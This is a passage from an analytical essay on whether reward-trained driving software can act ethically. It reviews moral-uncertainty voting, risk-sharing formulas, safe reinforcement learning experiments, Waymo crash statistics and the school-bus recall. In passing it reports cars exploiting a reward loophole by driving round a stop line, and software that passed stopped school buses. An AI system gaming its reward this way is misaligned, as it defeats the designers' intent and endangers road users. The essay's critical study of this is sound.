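It is also doubtful whether the prompts represent the theories they name. With the consequentialist prompt alone, the car tended to stay in its lane and rescued fewer people than with the other approaches, which is odd for a theory that judges actions by their results. In the milk task, GPT-4o-mini sometimes wrote that a move would wake a baby and go against its moral goals, but recommended it anyway. The larger GPT-4o reasoned better about a similar prompt. Until there is more research, Dubey and colleagues recommend their approach only for routine, low-stakes tasks, which excludes driving dilemmas.

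### Letting moral theories vote

Designers who are unsure which moral theory is correct could give each one its own reward and combine them. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) study how to do this in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. They assign each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct. The simplest method multiplies each theory's reward by its credence and adds up the results.

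The difficulty is that the theories have no common unit. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 1,000 does not change which actions it recommends, but it lets that theory dominate the sum. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tested two voting methods in small grid versions of the trolley problem. They chose the scores themselves, including these:

| Action | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score |
|---|---|---|
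| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing, so that the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |

In Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes, and a separate policy learns how to spend it. The theory with the higher credence almost always got its first choice. The program either pushed the man or did nothing. It hardly ever diverted the trolley, even though diverting it is the second choice of both theories whenever X is more than 2. In a simpler case with two options, the number of people in danger made no difference to the result either.

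Variance voting divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary, and then weights them by credence. Suppose X is 10, each theory has a credence of 50%, and the program only ever faces this one situation. The standard deviation of the utilitarian scores is 4.03 and that of the duty-based scores is 1.70, so one duty-based point counts for about 2.37 utilitarian points. The combined scores are:

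- pushing the man: −1 − 4 × 2.37 = −10.5
- diverting the trolley: −2 − 1 × 2.37 = −4.4
- doing nothing: −10 − 0 = −10

The program diverts the trolley. In the experiments, variance voting also chose this compromise when the two credences were fairly close.

Ecoffet and Lehman show that, once the standard deviations stop changing, variance voting is equivalent to training on a single weighted sum. Variance voting is therefore compatible with reward optimisation alone, and it adds a procedure for choosing the weights. Nash voting is not compatible, because several policies compete for control while the program is running.

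The weights in variance voting depend on which actions are available, which can produce strange results. Suppose the program can either divert the trolley towards one person (−1 under both theories) or let it hit ten people (−10 under utilitarianism, 0 under the duty-based theory). With 60% credence in utilitarianism, it diverts the trolley.

Adding a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the duty-based theory raises the standard deviations to about 139 and 4.5, even though the action is never the best choice under either theory. The utilitarian case for diverting the trolley is then worth 0.6 × 9/139 = 0.04, and the duty-based case for doing nothing is worth 0.4 × 1/4.5 = 0.09. The program therefore does nothing, and the trolley hits ten people instead of one. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their trained programs.

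For a self-driving car, the equivalent would be to add "accelerate into the crowd" to its list of actions. The car would never choose this action, but having it on the list could change which of the other people the car hits.

Both methods let designers train a program with many different credences and change them later without retraining. Someone would still have to decide what the credences should be.

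Ranking duties avoids the need to measure them in a common unit. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a program whose duty to rescue a drowning person conflicts with its duty not to push someone else off a bridge into the water. Feedback from a moral judge taught the program to put the rescue first. This works for two duties with a clear order, but a car that always put one duty first would let even a tiny risk of violating it override every other duty, as any lexical priority does.

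### A separate rule for dilemmas

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design that uses a reward in ordinary traffic and a different rule in dilemmas. The reward covers progress, traffic law, the distance to other road users, and collisions. Each road user has a weight, called an ethical valence, which multiplies the penalties for getting too close to that person or hitting them. A car would therefore leave more room for someone with a higher valence.

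If the car predicts that every action will cause a collision, it stops choosing by the reward. Instead, it estimates the expected harm to each person from the probability of each outcome, the change in speed in the crash and the person's vulnerability. It then applies one of three rules:

- The utilitarian rule minimises the total harm, after multiplying each person's harm by their valence.
- The egalitarian rule also takes account of how unequally the harm is distributed.
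- The contractarian rule, which draws on the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the greatest harm to any one person while keeping the harm to others below a danger threshold. The car must also obey traffic law and not endanger people who were not involved.

These rules can lead to different decisions even with the same valences. In the example with two pedestrians, a cyclist and a barrier, suppose the passenger's valence is 1.5, everyone else's is 1, and harm means the risk of death. Hitting the barrier then scores 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, hitting the cyclist scores 0.5, and staying in lane scores 0.4 for each of the two pedestrians, or 0.8 in total. Under the utilitarian rule, the car hits the barrier, because 0.45 is the lowest total.

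The contractarian rule excludes the cyclist, who was not involved. If we ignore the danger threshold, the car then stays in lane, because 0.4 is less than 0.45. Expected deaths rise from 0.3 to 0.8.

Evans and colleagues argue that reward terms for progress and distance make no sense once a collision is certain. That is a good reason to ignore those terms in an emergency, but not necessarily to abandon the reward. For a single decision, designers could add a penalty to the reward for the harm that the chosen rule minimises, and make it large enough to outweigh everything else. Keeping the rule separate would still make it easier to inspect and change.

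Evans and colleagues want the valences to reflect what the public finds acceptable, and mention age group, gender and type of road user as possible criteria. Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act would rule out using age or gender in a dilemma. Their chapter proposes a design that could be tested, but reports no simulation results to show that it works.

### Getting out the verdict that went in

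In every experiment with results, the researchers either supplied the moral verdicts or chose who or what would supply them. Wu and Lin wrote the rules behind their human records, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the scores in their tables, and Dubey and colleagues wrote the prompts. The best-performing version of the Ethical Decision Head was trained on a reward that apparently already penalised the injuries counted in its utilitarian test.

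These experiments therefore support the optimisation claim in simple settings, where training can produce a policy that usually follows a stated theory if the theory's verdict is in the reward. They provide almost no evidence about whether the theory is right. If the codebook had required the car to injure as many pedestrians as possible, and the environment reward had matched it, the same training would probably have produced a policy that agreed with the codebook about as often.

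The simulation experiments also don't show whether a policy would behave well on a real road. The Ethical Decision Head receives exact pedestrian counts, while a real car must estimate from its sensors how many people are ahead and how badly it would injure them. Researchers could add errors to the counts and measure how quickly agreement falls. They could also leave every scenario involving a cyclist out of training, then test the policy on those scenarios.

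A harder test would begin several seconds before the emergency, because a car's earlier speed affects whether it ends up in a dilemma. The Ethical Decision Head starts when a collision is unavoidable, and Mbrice and colleagues blocked the brake in their experiment. A real car could brake while it steered, which would reduce the impact speed and might change which action does the least harm.

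## Simulation experiments on risk in ordinary traffic

Some philosophers think driving dilemmas are the wrong test of a self-driving car, however well researchers simulate them. In *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids found important differences between programming cars and the trolley problem. Carmakers plan ahead under uncertainty, share the decision among many people, and have to consider who is morally and legally responsible for a crash, a question the trolley problem leaves out.

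Johannes Himmelreich, in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), recommended studying mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic, instead of trolley dilemmas. A dilemma requires a car to have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose whom it hits, and he doubted that this happens often. Every car with the same software makes mundane choices in the same way, so even small effects add up.

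Geoff Keeling defended trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020). He argued that a thought experiment can be useful even if its scenario never happens, because its purpose is to isolate one moral consideration. He also argued that decisions about risk depend partly on judgements about outcomes that are certain. For instance, engineers can't decide how much danger to a cyclist would justify making a passenger safer until they know how the two people's deaths compare morally.

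Keeling is right that dilemmas can help designers set the weights in a reward. But a car with good weights may still get into dilemmas that more cautious driving would have avoided, and only a test in ordinary traffic can show whether it does.

Ordinary traffic also involves trade-offs between people, although nobody would notice them on a single trip. Suppose a fleet of cars passes cyclists on narrow roads ten million times a year, each time with another car coming the other way. The designers have to choose how much room to leave the cyclist:

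| Gap | Cyclists seriously injured | People in oncoming cars seriously injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 1.5 metres | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Almost all of these trips end without injury, but over a year the wider gap shifts some injuries from cyclists to people in cars. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a statistical trolley problem. Unlike Foot's driver, the cars could also wait behind the cyclist, which would protect both groups but delay the passengers.

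### Principles for sharing out risk

In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp present software that compares possible paths for a car and estimates the risk each path poses to everyone nearby. According to Li and Okhrin's summary, the software then weighs five considerations: the total risk, the position of the worst-off person, equal treatment, responsibility, and a limit on the risk to any individual.

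To calculate risk, Geisslinger and colleagues estimate the harm of a collision on a scale from 0 to 1 with a formula that Li and Okhrin later adopted:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(4.457 − 0.177Δv − c))

Here Δv is roughly how much the collision changes a road user's speed, and c depends on the direction of impact (0.244 from the side, −0.431 from behind). The lighter party's speed changes more. For example, a 1,500 kg car might hit a 75 kg pedestrian from the side at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). If the formula takes speeds in metres per second, Δv is 9.5 for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car, so the harm is about 0.07 for the pedestrian and 0.016 for the person in the car. At twice the speed, the pedestrian's harm rises to 0.30.

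Li and Okhrin list the same coefficients for a pedestrian and for a driver with a seat belt, so the difference in harm comes only from the difference in mass. The formula probably understates how much more vulnerable the pedestrian is.

Three of the principles have simple formulas. For n people with risks R₁ to Rₙ:

- Total risk: the average of all the risks, (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n.
- Equality: the average difference between two people's risks, taken over every possible pair.
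- Worst case: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is, raised to a power of at least 1.

A lower value is better for each of them. In the example with the two gaps, the two people are the cyclist and the oncoming driver, and their risks are measured in injuries per ten million passes. The 1-metre gap is better under the total-risk principle (an average of 4.5 instead of 5), while the 1.5-metre gap is better under the equality principle (a difference of 0 instead of 7). If the two principles have equal weight, the wider gap has the better combined score, 5 compared with 11.5, although it results in one more injured person a year.

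With equal weights, the score can also improve when one person is put in more danger and nobody is made safer. Suppose that, starting from the gap of 1 metre, the software raises the oncoming driver's risk from 1 to 4 and leaves the cyclist's risk unchanged. The average risk rises from 4.5 to 6, but the difference falls from 7 to 4, so the sum improves from 11.5 to 10.

This holds for any number of people. Raising the lowest of n risks by a small amount x increases the average risk by x/n but reduces the average difference by 2x/n. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a familiar objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Designers can prevent it by giving total risk at least twice the weight of equality.

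The worst-case principle can outweigh the other two because it does not account for probability. For example, a cyclist's risk might be eight in ten million, while the harm in a collision might be 0.3. With equal weights, lowering that harm to 0.29 would improve the score more than removing the risk.

In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues analysed the effects of their principles for distributing risk. Their planner calculates a path from formulas based on these principles and does not learn, so its results are not evidence about training. It does show that engineers can express such principles in a form that a car can use.

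### Li and Okhrin's experiment

Li and Okhrin used the same three principles to train the policy of their agent, EthicAR, in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in US cities. They then tested it on 75 scenes not used in training. The policy chooses a speed, a position across the road and a time in which to reach them, and conventional control software steers and accelerates the car.

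The agent has an ethical cost separate from its ordinary reward for driving. This cost is the sum of three terms, for total risk, equality and worst case, each multiplied by 3.33. Since total risk and equality have equal weight, the agent can lower its cost by levelling down, which means making risks more equal by raising the risk to those who are safer. Li and Okhrin also trained "selfish" agents, whose cost counts only the risk to their own car.

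To calculate the probability of a collision, the software first predicts where each nearby road user will go. If the outlines of the car and the other road user never overlap on the predicted paths, the probability is zero. If they do overlap, it is

P = e^(−D²/2)

where D is the distance between their positions, measured in standard deviations of the prediction error.

This method saves computing time, but it can misjudge danger badly. It assigns a collision probability of zero to a car predicted to pass 10 centimetres from a cyclist, although the cyclist might wobble. The formula can also understate the danger when the outlines do overlap. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, are predicted to meet with their centres 1.5 metres apart. They will collide unless their centres are at least 30 centimetres further apart than predicted. If we consider only sideways errors, with a standard deviation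 of half a metre, the true probability of a collision is about 73%, but the formula gives 1.1% because D is 3.

Li and Okhrin set the limit on the expected total cost at 0.6, 0.75 or 1.0. During training, the program maximises

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and adjusts λ as it goes. While the cost is above the limit, λ rises and the cost counts for more. For any fixed λ, this is the same as training on a single reward with the ethical cost as a penalty. The constraint therefore works partly as a method of finding a suitable penalty automatically.

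Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the cost was close to zero most of the time. The agent trained for 1.5 million steps of a tenth of a second, or about 42 hours of driving, and might learn little from the few dangerous seconds. It stores its experience and replays some of it during training, so Li and Okhrin made it replay a moment more often if its predictions of the reward or the cost were badly wrong, with more weight on the larger of the two errors.

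Li and Okhrin also built versions without some of these parts:

- One kept the constraint but had no special replay.
- Another kept both but lacked the network's memory of recent moments.
- A third had no constraint, and Li and Okhrin put the ethical cost into its reward as a penalty. This is the version that relies on reward optimisation alone.
- The last trained on the ordinary reward and had no ethical cost at all.

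### Where the improvement came from

The table gives the mean risk to other road users in the test scenes, for agents whose cost function covered everyone's risk. Agents trained on reward alone have no limit, so their figures are the same in every column.

| Agent | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without the ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Reward with the ethical cost as a penalty | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
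| Constraint and special replay, no memory | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| Constraint and memory, no special replay | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Full agent | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

Adding the ethical cost to the reward lowered the risk to others by 60%, from 0.398 to 0.158. The full agent with the strictest limit lowered it to 0.071. A single reward that included the danger to other people therefore achieved about three quarters of the total improvement.

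The constraint alone cannot explain the rest of the improvement. At the strictest limit, the agent with a constraint but no special replay scored 0.165, slightly worse than the agent with the penalty. Combining the constraint with both the memory and the replay worked much better than combining it with either one. Li and Okhrin did not report an agent with the penalty, the memory and a replay method designed for rare dangers, so these results don't show whether the constraint was necessary.

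The comparison also favours the constraint because Li and Okhrin tried three limits for each constrained agent but report only one version of the penalty. A larger penalty might have lowered the risk further, perhaps by making the car slower. The paper reports risk and comfort in the test scenes, but not how many trips each agent completed or how long the trips took, so readers cannot tell how much progress each agent gave up for safety.

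The scores also varied widely. The full agent had a mean of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.074, while the agent with the penalty had a mean of 0.158 and a standard deviation of 0.135. If the standard deviations describe the spread over 75 independent scenes, the difference between the means is nearly five times its standard error, and chance is unlikely to explain it. The difference could easily be due to chance if they describe the spread over five training runs, because it is then only about 1.3 times its standard error. A standard deviation as large as the mean suggests that most scenes involved little risk and a few involved a great deal.

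Li and Okhrin scored the agents on the same measure of risk that the ethical cost used in training. The agent trained on the ordinary reward received no information about this risk, so it was always likely to do worse. The test would also miss any fault in the measure. If an agent learned to pass cyclists at 10 centimetres, those passes would count as free of risk in both training and testing.

These figures are also not probabilities of injury. If speeds are in metres per second, the harm formula gives about 0.06 for two equal cars that collide head-on at 10 metres per second each. Yet Li and Okhrin report a risk of 0.7 at a junction where two cars were turning and did not collide. Their figures may be in other units or may be the sum of several people's risks. They can still be used to compare how well agents did on the same measure.

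### Did the agents learn to protect other people?

If the ethical cost made the car drive more considerately, agents trained with it should put others at less risk than selfish agents of the same design. Li and Okhrin's results allow ten such comparisons. The agent trained with the ethical cost put others at less risk in five, including all three for the full agent, and the selfish agent did so in the other five.

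When the cost was a penalty in the reward, the ethical and selfish agents were almost equal, at 0.158 and 0.164, and both were far below the 0.398 of the agent with neither cost. Most of the benefit to other people in this design therefore came from making the car avoid danger to itself. A crash usually endangers both parties, so a car that keeps its distance to protect its passenger also protects the other driver.

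The full ethical agent's own car was at less risk than the full selfish agent's at the two stricter limits (0.029 against 0.041, and 0.031 against 0.044), but at more risk at the loosest limit (0.031 against 0.025). Li and Okhrin conclude that ethical behaviour also benefits the car itself.

That is good for road safety, but it makes ordinary traffic a weak test of ethics. The moral question is hardest where people's interests conflict, as when a heavy car passes a cyclist who could die in a collision that would barely shake the passenger. To test whether a car gives enough weight to the cyclist's safety, researchers need many scenes in which protecting the cyclist makes the passenger worse off in some way.

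Li and Okhrin describe four scenes in detail. In one, the car followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The full agent stayed behind the cyclist, while the three comparison agents tried to overtake with little room. In another, a car turned right into the agent's path. The full agent gave way although it had priority. The agent trained on the ordinary reward and the one without special replay hit the turning car, and the agent without memory narrowly avoided it.

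At a junction where an oncoming car was turning left, the agent trained on the ordinary reward failed to slow down and crashed. The full agent and the one without memory slowed down and let the other car turn. In the fourth scene, the agent's car and an oncoming car were both turning left. Every agent gave way, but the one trained on the ordinary reward came within 0.4 seconds of a collision.

These scenes make the averages easier to understand, and the crashes are evidence that doesn't depend on the risk formula. But Li and Okhrin chose the scenes, and they left out the agent with the ethical cost in its reward, both here and when they compared how often agents combined a high risk with less than two seconds to a collision. The four scenes therefore show how agents failed when their reward ignored the danger to others, but not how an agent with a better reward would have handled the same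 situations.

The published averages separate the agent's own car from everyone else but combine pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. They therefore cannot show whether the car meets the German Ethics Commission's condition that risk must decrease equally for every road user. Li and Okhrin treat all road users alike but say designers could give pedestrians and cyclists extra weight.

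The agents also had better information than a real car would. Li and Okhrin assumed that the car detects everyone accurately. For pedestrians and cyclists, they calculated the risk from the paths these people took in the recordings, with some random error added, whereas a real car has to predict those paths.

All the figures so far come from the August 2025 version of the study. In the version revised that November, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, Li and Okhrin (2025) report results from two benchmarks and five random starting points for training. When they matched the agents for success at the driving task, their method reduced the frequency of conflicts by 25% to 45% (in traffic research, "conflicts" generally means near-collisions). Measures of comfort stayed within 5%.

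Matching the agents for success is an important improvement, because it stops a car from looking safer simply by failing to finish its trips. The new result is also more modest than the 82% fall in mean risk, from 0.398 to 0.071, although the two measure different things and may use different comparisons. Near-collisions are easier to interpret than the risk score, and the revised figure better shows how much the whole method helps.

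### Rewards that depend on following norms

Li and Okhrin's ethical cost covers only the danger of collisions. A car can treat people badly without endangering them, for example by blocking a crossing or pushing into a queue. Traffic law includes some of the norms against this, and drivers learn the unwritten ones from each other.

*HAVA* (2025), by Kryspin Varys and colleagues, combines written norms, represented as explicit rules, with unwritten norms learned from data. The method monitors how well the agent complies with both and summarises that record as a number, the agent's reputation, which multiplies the reward. An agent with a poor record therefore receives less reward for the same progress. If arriving is worth 25 points, for instance, an agent with a reputation of 0.6 would receive 15.

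The norms affect training through the reward and do not override the policy, so this can still count as reward optimisation alone. Because the reputation depends on past behaviour, the reward is Markov only if the state includes the reputation. The reputation also differs from an ordinary penalty, because the reward lost through a breach depends on how much the agent could earn afterwards. Breaking a norm just before the end of a trip could therefore lose the agent less reward than breaking it at the start.

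Multiplying rewards by reputation can cause a problem when rewards are negative. If a designer multiplied a collision penalty of 15 points by a reputation of 0.6, the agent would lose only 9 points. The agents with the worst records would then lose the fewest points for a crash. Designers can avoid this by applying the reputation only to positive rewards.

Varys and colleagues tested the method on several problems, including one in simulated traffic, and found that combining written and unwritten norms worked better than using either alone. This result supports the claim that a reward can teach an agent to follow stated norms. It is little evidence of how risk is shared, because a car can obey every rule it was given and still pass closer to cyclists than to vans. Learned norms can also include drivers' bad habits.

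### What simple rewards can produce at scale

The agents in Li and Okhrin's first version needed a special replay method partly because they encountered so little danger in 42 hours of driving. This problem can also be solved with more experience. Gigaflow, the self-play system whose method the Tartu researchers followed, generates about 42 years of driving every hour on one computer with eight graphics processors, so even rare events happen often enough for an ordinary training program to learn from them.

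*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained without any recordings of human driving. The policy outperformed earlier systems on three independent benchmarks, including tests on recorded scenes with human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

This is the strongest evidence of what training on a reward can achieve. Nobody showed the policy how to merge or give way, and much of what looks like courtesy can develop because both cars lose points in a collision. The result supports the optimisation claim for avoiding crashes, and it covers far more driving than any of the dilemma experiments. It also suggests that smaller systems sometimes fail because they were trained too little, although the Tartu cars that drove round the stop line show that more training can't correct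 a reward with a loophole.

An average time between incidents does not show who was in danger. At one incident per car every 17.5 years, a fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would have about 570 a year. If the cars hit cyclists in 400 of these, that would raise a serious question about the software's fairness, which could not be seen from the average.

Self-play will not answer that question unless the reward distinguishes between the people at risk. Suppose a bus and a bicycle each lose two points when they collide. The penalties are equal, although the cyclist may die and the bus driver may be unhurt. A policy trained on this reward learns to avoid collisions, but the reward gives it no incentive to take extra care around cyclists, except where their movements are harder to predict.

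Researchers could find out by recording who was involved in each simulated incident and estimating the harm to each person with a separate crash model. They could then retrain the same system with a larger penalty for hitting cyclists and check whether injuries fell or shifted to other people. In the example with the two gaps, a policy that minimises the number of people injured leaves a gap of one metre, which results in nine injuries instead of ten, eight of them to cyclists.

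## What vehicles on public roads can and cannot show

Driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) on public roads by June 2026, according to Waymo's published safety figures. They meet real cyclists and pedestrians, so their record avoids the main weakness of a simulation. But this record is evidence about reward optimisation only to the extent that a reward determines how the cars drive.

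### How developers train their cars

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two ways the company's software learns to drive. In a simulator, it uses reinforcement learning, and a separate AI system called the Critic evaluates its driving. The Critic also searches recordings from real streets for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the software to learn from. This second method is closer to imitation. In earlier years, Waymo relied heavily on recordings of human drivers.

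The networks that learn in these ways are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to copy what they do. The network in the car has therefore learned partly by copying another network.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate validation layer in the car checks each path the network proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer is itself an AI system and uses some reinforcement learning. In a driving dilemma, every path risks a collision, and Waymo does not explain how the layer would choose between them.

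People also make some of the decisions. Staff in remote offices respond to queries the cars send, and managers apply twelve acceptance criteria before a major change goes on the road, as Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains.

Waymo's cars do not rely on reward optimisation alone. If they drive well, that is due to the whole system, and any bad driving may have a cause other than the reward.

Waymo's two accounts of its training do not give the terms of the reward or their weights. The Critic checks for unsafe or illegal driving, jerky progress and uncomfortable braking, but Waymo does not say how much comfort would offset a given danger to a pedestrian, or whether a passenger's injury counts as much as a cyclist's. It also does not say how often the validation layer rejects a path.

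Nvidia's driving model, Alpamayo, combines the same two kinds of training. The model takes in camera images and the car's recent movements, writes a short explanation of what to do and why, and produces a path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) says the model first learns to reproduce example explanations and recorded driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) says reinforcement learning follows.

A Waymo executive told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that competitors increasingly rely on single "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands. He considers this risky, though he is talking about his company's rivals. An end-to-end system does not have to be trained by reward optimisation alone, because a developer can train the whole network by imitation, without a reward.

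### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Robotaxis do a lot of their driving late at night, when human drivers crash more often, so a comparison with the average driver can mislead. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues accounted for this by matching 127 million driverless miles to human crash rates for the same counties, days and times. A person who drove when and where Waymo's cars did would have 41% to 71% more crashes than the average driver.

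Compared with this benchmark, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%) and 90% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone (78% to 100%). These figures count crashes regardless of who caused them. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the study after peer review, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

The study's summary does not divide the results by type of road user. An earlier peer-reviewed paper did, over 56.7 million miles. It found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 82% fewer with injured cyclists, and the figure for motorcyclists was also 82%, according to Waymo. The company's own figures for 271.3 million miles, which have not been through peer review at that mileage, are similar:

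| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Anyone | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers, points out that if one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share shrinks. In Waymo's figures, the three groups in the table account for about 20% of the expected injury crashes but 13% of the actual ones. This is evidence against the suspicion that the cars protect their passengers at the expense of people outside.

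The numbers are small, however. If nine crashes injured cyclists, the long-run average number of such crashes over the same distance could plausibly be from about 4 to 17. Dividing the nine by city or type of manoeuvre would leave very few in each group to analyse.

Waymo's researchers acknowledge other limits. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raise the injury crash rate for human drivers, using a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without this correction, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Deaths are too rare for a direct comparison, and the benchmark on Waymo's data page excludes motorways.

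Most of these studies come from Waymo, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Crashes serious enough to report to the police were 68% less frequent overall, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco and 4% more frequent in Austin, where the sample was small.

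The Institute could calculate these rates only for Waymo, because American companies must report crashes but not mileage, and the others do not publish theirs.

### Safer driving with a worse trade-off

A car can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still give cyclists too little room. Human drivers injure people mainly because they are distracted, tired, drunk or speeding, and software can avoid most of those crashes without making a single difficult trade-off. The invented figures below show how this could hide a fault in the reward:

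| Injuries per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, from inattention or speeding | 60 | 3 |
| Cyclists, from inattention or speeding | 35 | 2 |
| Cyclists, from passing too close | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 15 |

Compared with human drivers, the robotaxis cause 85% fewer injuries overall and 70% fewer among cyclists. But passing too close doubles the number of cyclists they injure. If their designers copied the gap that human drivers leave, cyclists' injuries would fall from 12 to about 7 (or fewer, since an attentive driver can pass more safely). The comparison with human drivers does not reveal this problem, because injuries fall both overall and among cyclists.

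Just as total deaths can hide an increase for one group of road users, a group's average can hide an increase for some of its members, such as children getting off school buses.

Crash rates provide even less evidence about how the cars handle dilemmas. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a death or serious injury in 271.3 million miles, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even if all three crashes had involved dilemmas, three cases would be too few to show how the cars weigh one person's life against another's.

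### Cars that passed stopped school buses

A single incident can provide evidence that averages can't, if investigators can find out why the car acted as it did. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* recounts how a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise drove over a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). A car might do this because its sensors miss the person underneath it, because a rule tells it to pull over after any collision, or because its reward sets too large a penalty for blocking the road. The incident would look the same from outside in each case, so investigators need the car's internal records to tell these causes apart.

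Waymo has given a fuller explanation of a fault in autumn 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on while children could still be crossing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a document that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the company attributes this to two causes:

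- The software included features to keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses.
- A new release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The cars then sometimes concluded that they were blocking the school bus, or another priority vehicle, and moved off.

The fault affected 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. In November, Waymo updated the software so that the cars no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying still for a school bus.

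On this account, the cars had detected the bus, and a mistaken prediction triggered the behaviour. But the software also ranked two duties wrongly, since a car should not drive past a school bus while children are crossing, even if it is blocking the bus.

A weighted sum could produce the same fault. Suppose a car gains 4 points for clearing the way for a priority vehicle and loses 3 for passing a stopped school bus. If it estimates a 30% chance that it is blocking the bus, moving off scores 4 × 0.3 − 3 = −1.8, so it stays. If a new prediction method raises the estimate to 90%, moving off scores 4 × 0.9 − 3 = 0.6, so it goes. The weights were wrong before the change, but nobody would have noticed until another part of the software changed. Any penalty above 4 would keep the car still whatever the estimate, as would a rule that ranks staying still first.

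The recall report does not show whether the real priority came from a reward, a hand-written rule or something the network had learned. It also does not show why the validation layer, which is supposed to check compliance with traffic law, let the cars through.

The software update did not end the problem, and Waymo had received at least four more violations by late January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That alone does not prove that the update failed, because the period after it was longer than the period before. Investigators would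 also need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who passed them illegally more than 10,000 times a year in Austin. A fair comparison also needs the number of times each group encountered a school bus, since human drivers meet far more of them. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving while its buses were running, and a district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused. Managers made that trade-off between children's safety and the taxi service, which no reward inside the car could have settled.

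### A wrong answer from a remote worker

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

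The remote worker made an obvious mistake, but the car's perception may also have been at fault, since it needed human help with flashing lights on a clear, dry morning. Its designers had also allowed a single wrong answer to set the car moving. They could have programmed it to wait until both the worker and its own sensors indicated that the signals were off. The Board had not determined the probable cause when it published the report.

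In this incident, the car first stopped, and it might have stayed there if nobody had answered. Because a human decision changed what the car did, the incident is not evidence against reward optimisation alone. If anything, it counts against assuming that human involvement makes a car's decisions more ethical.

### The speed before an emergency

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near her primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

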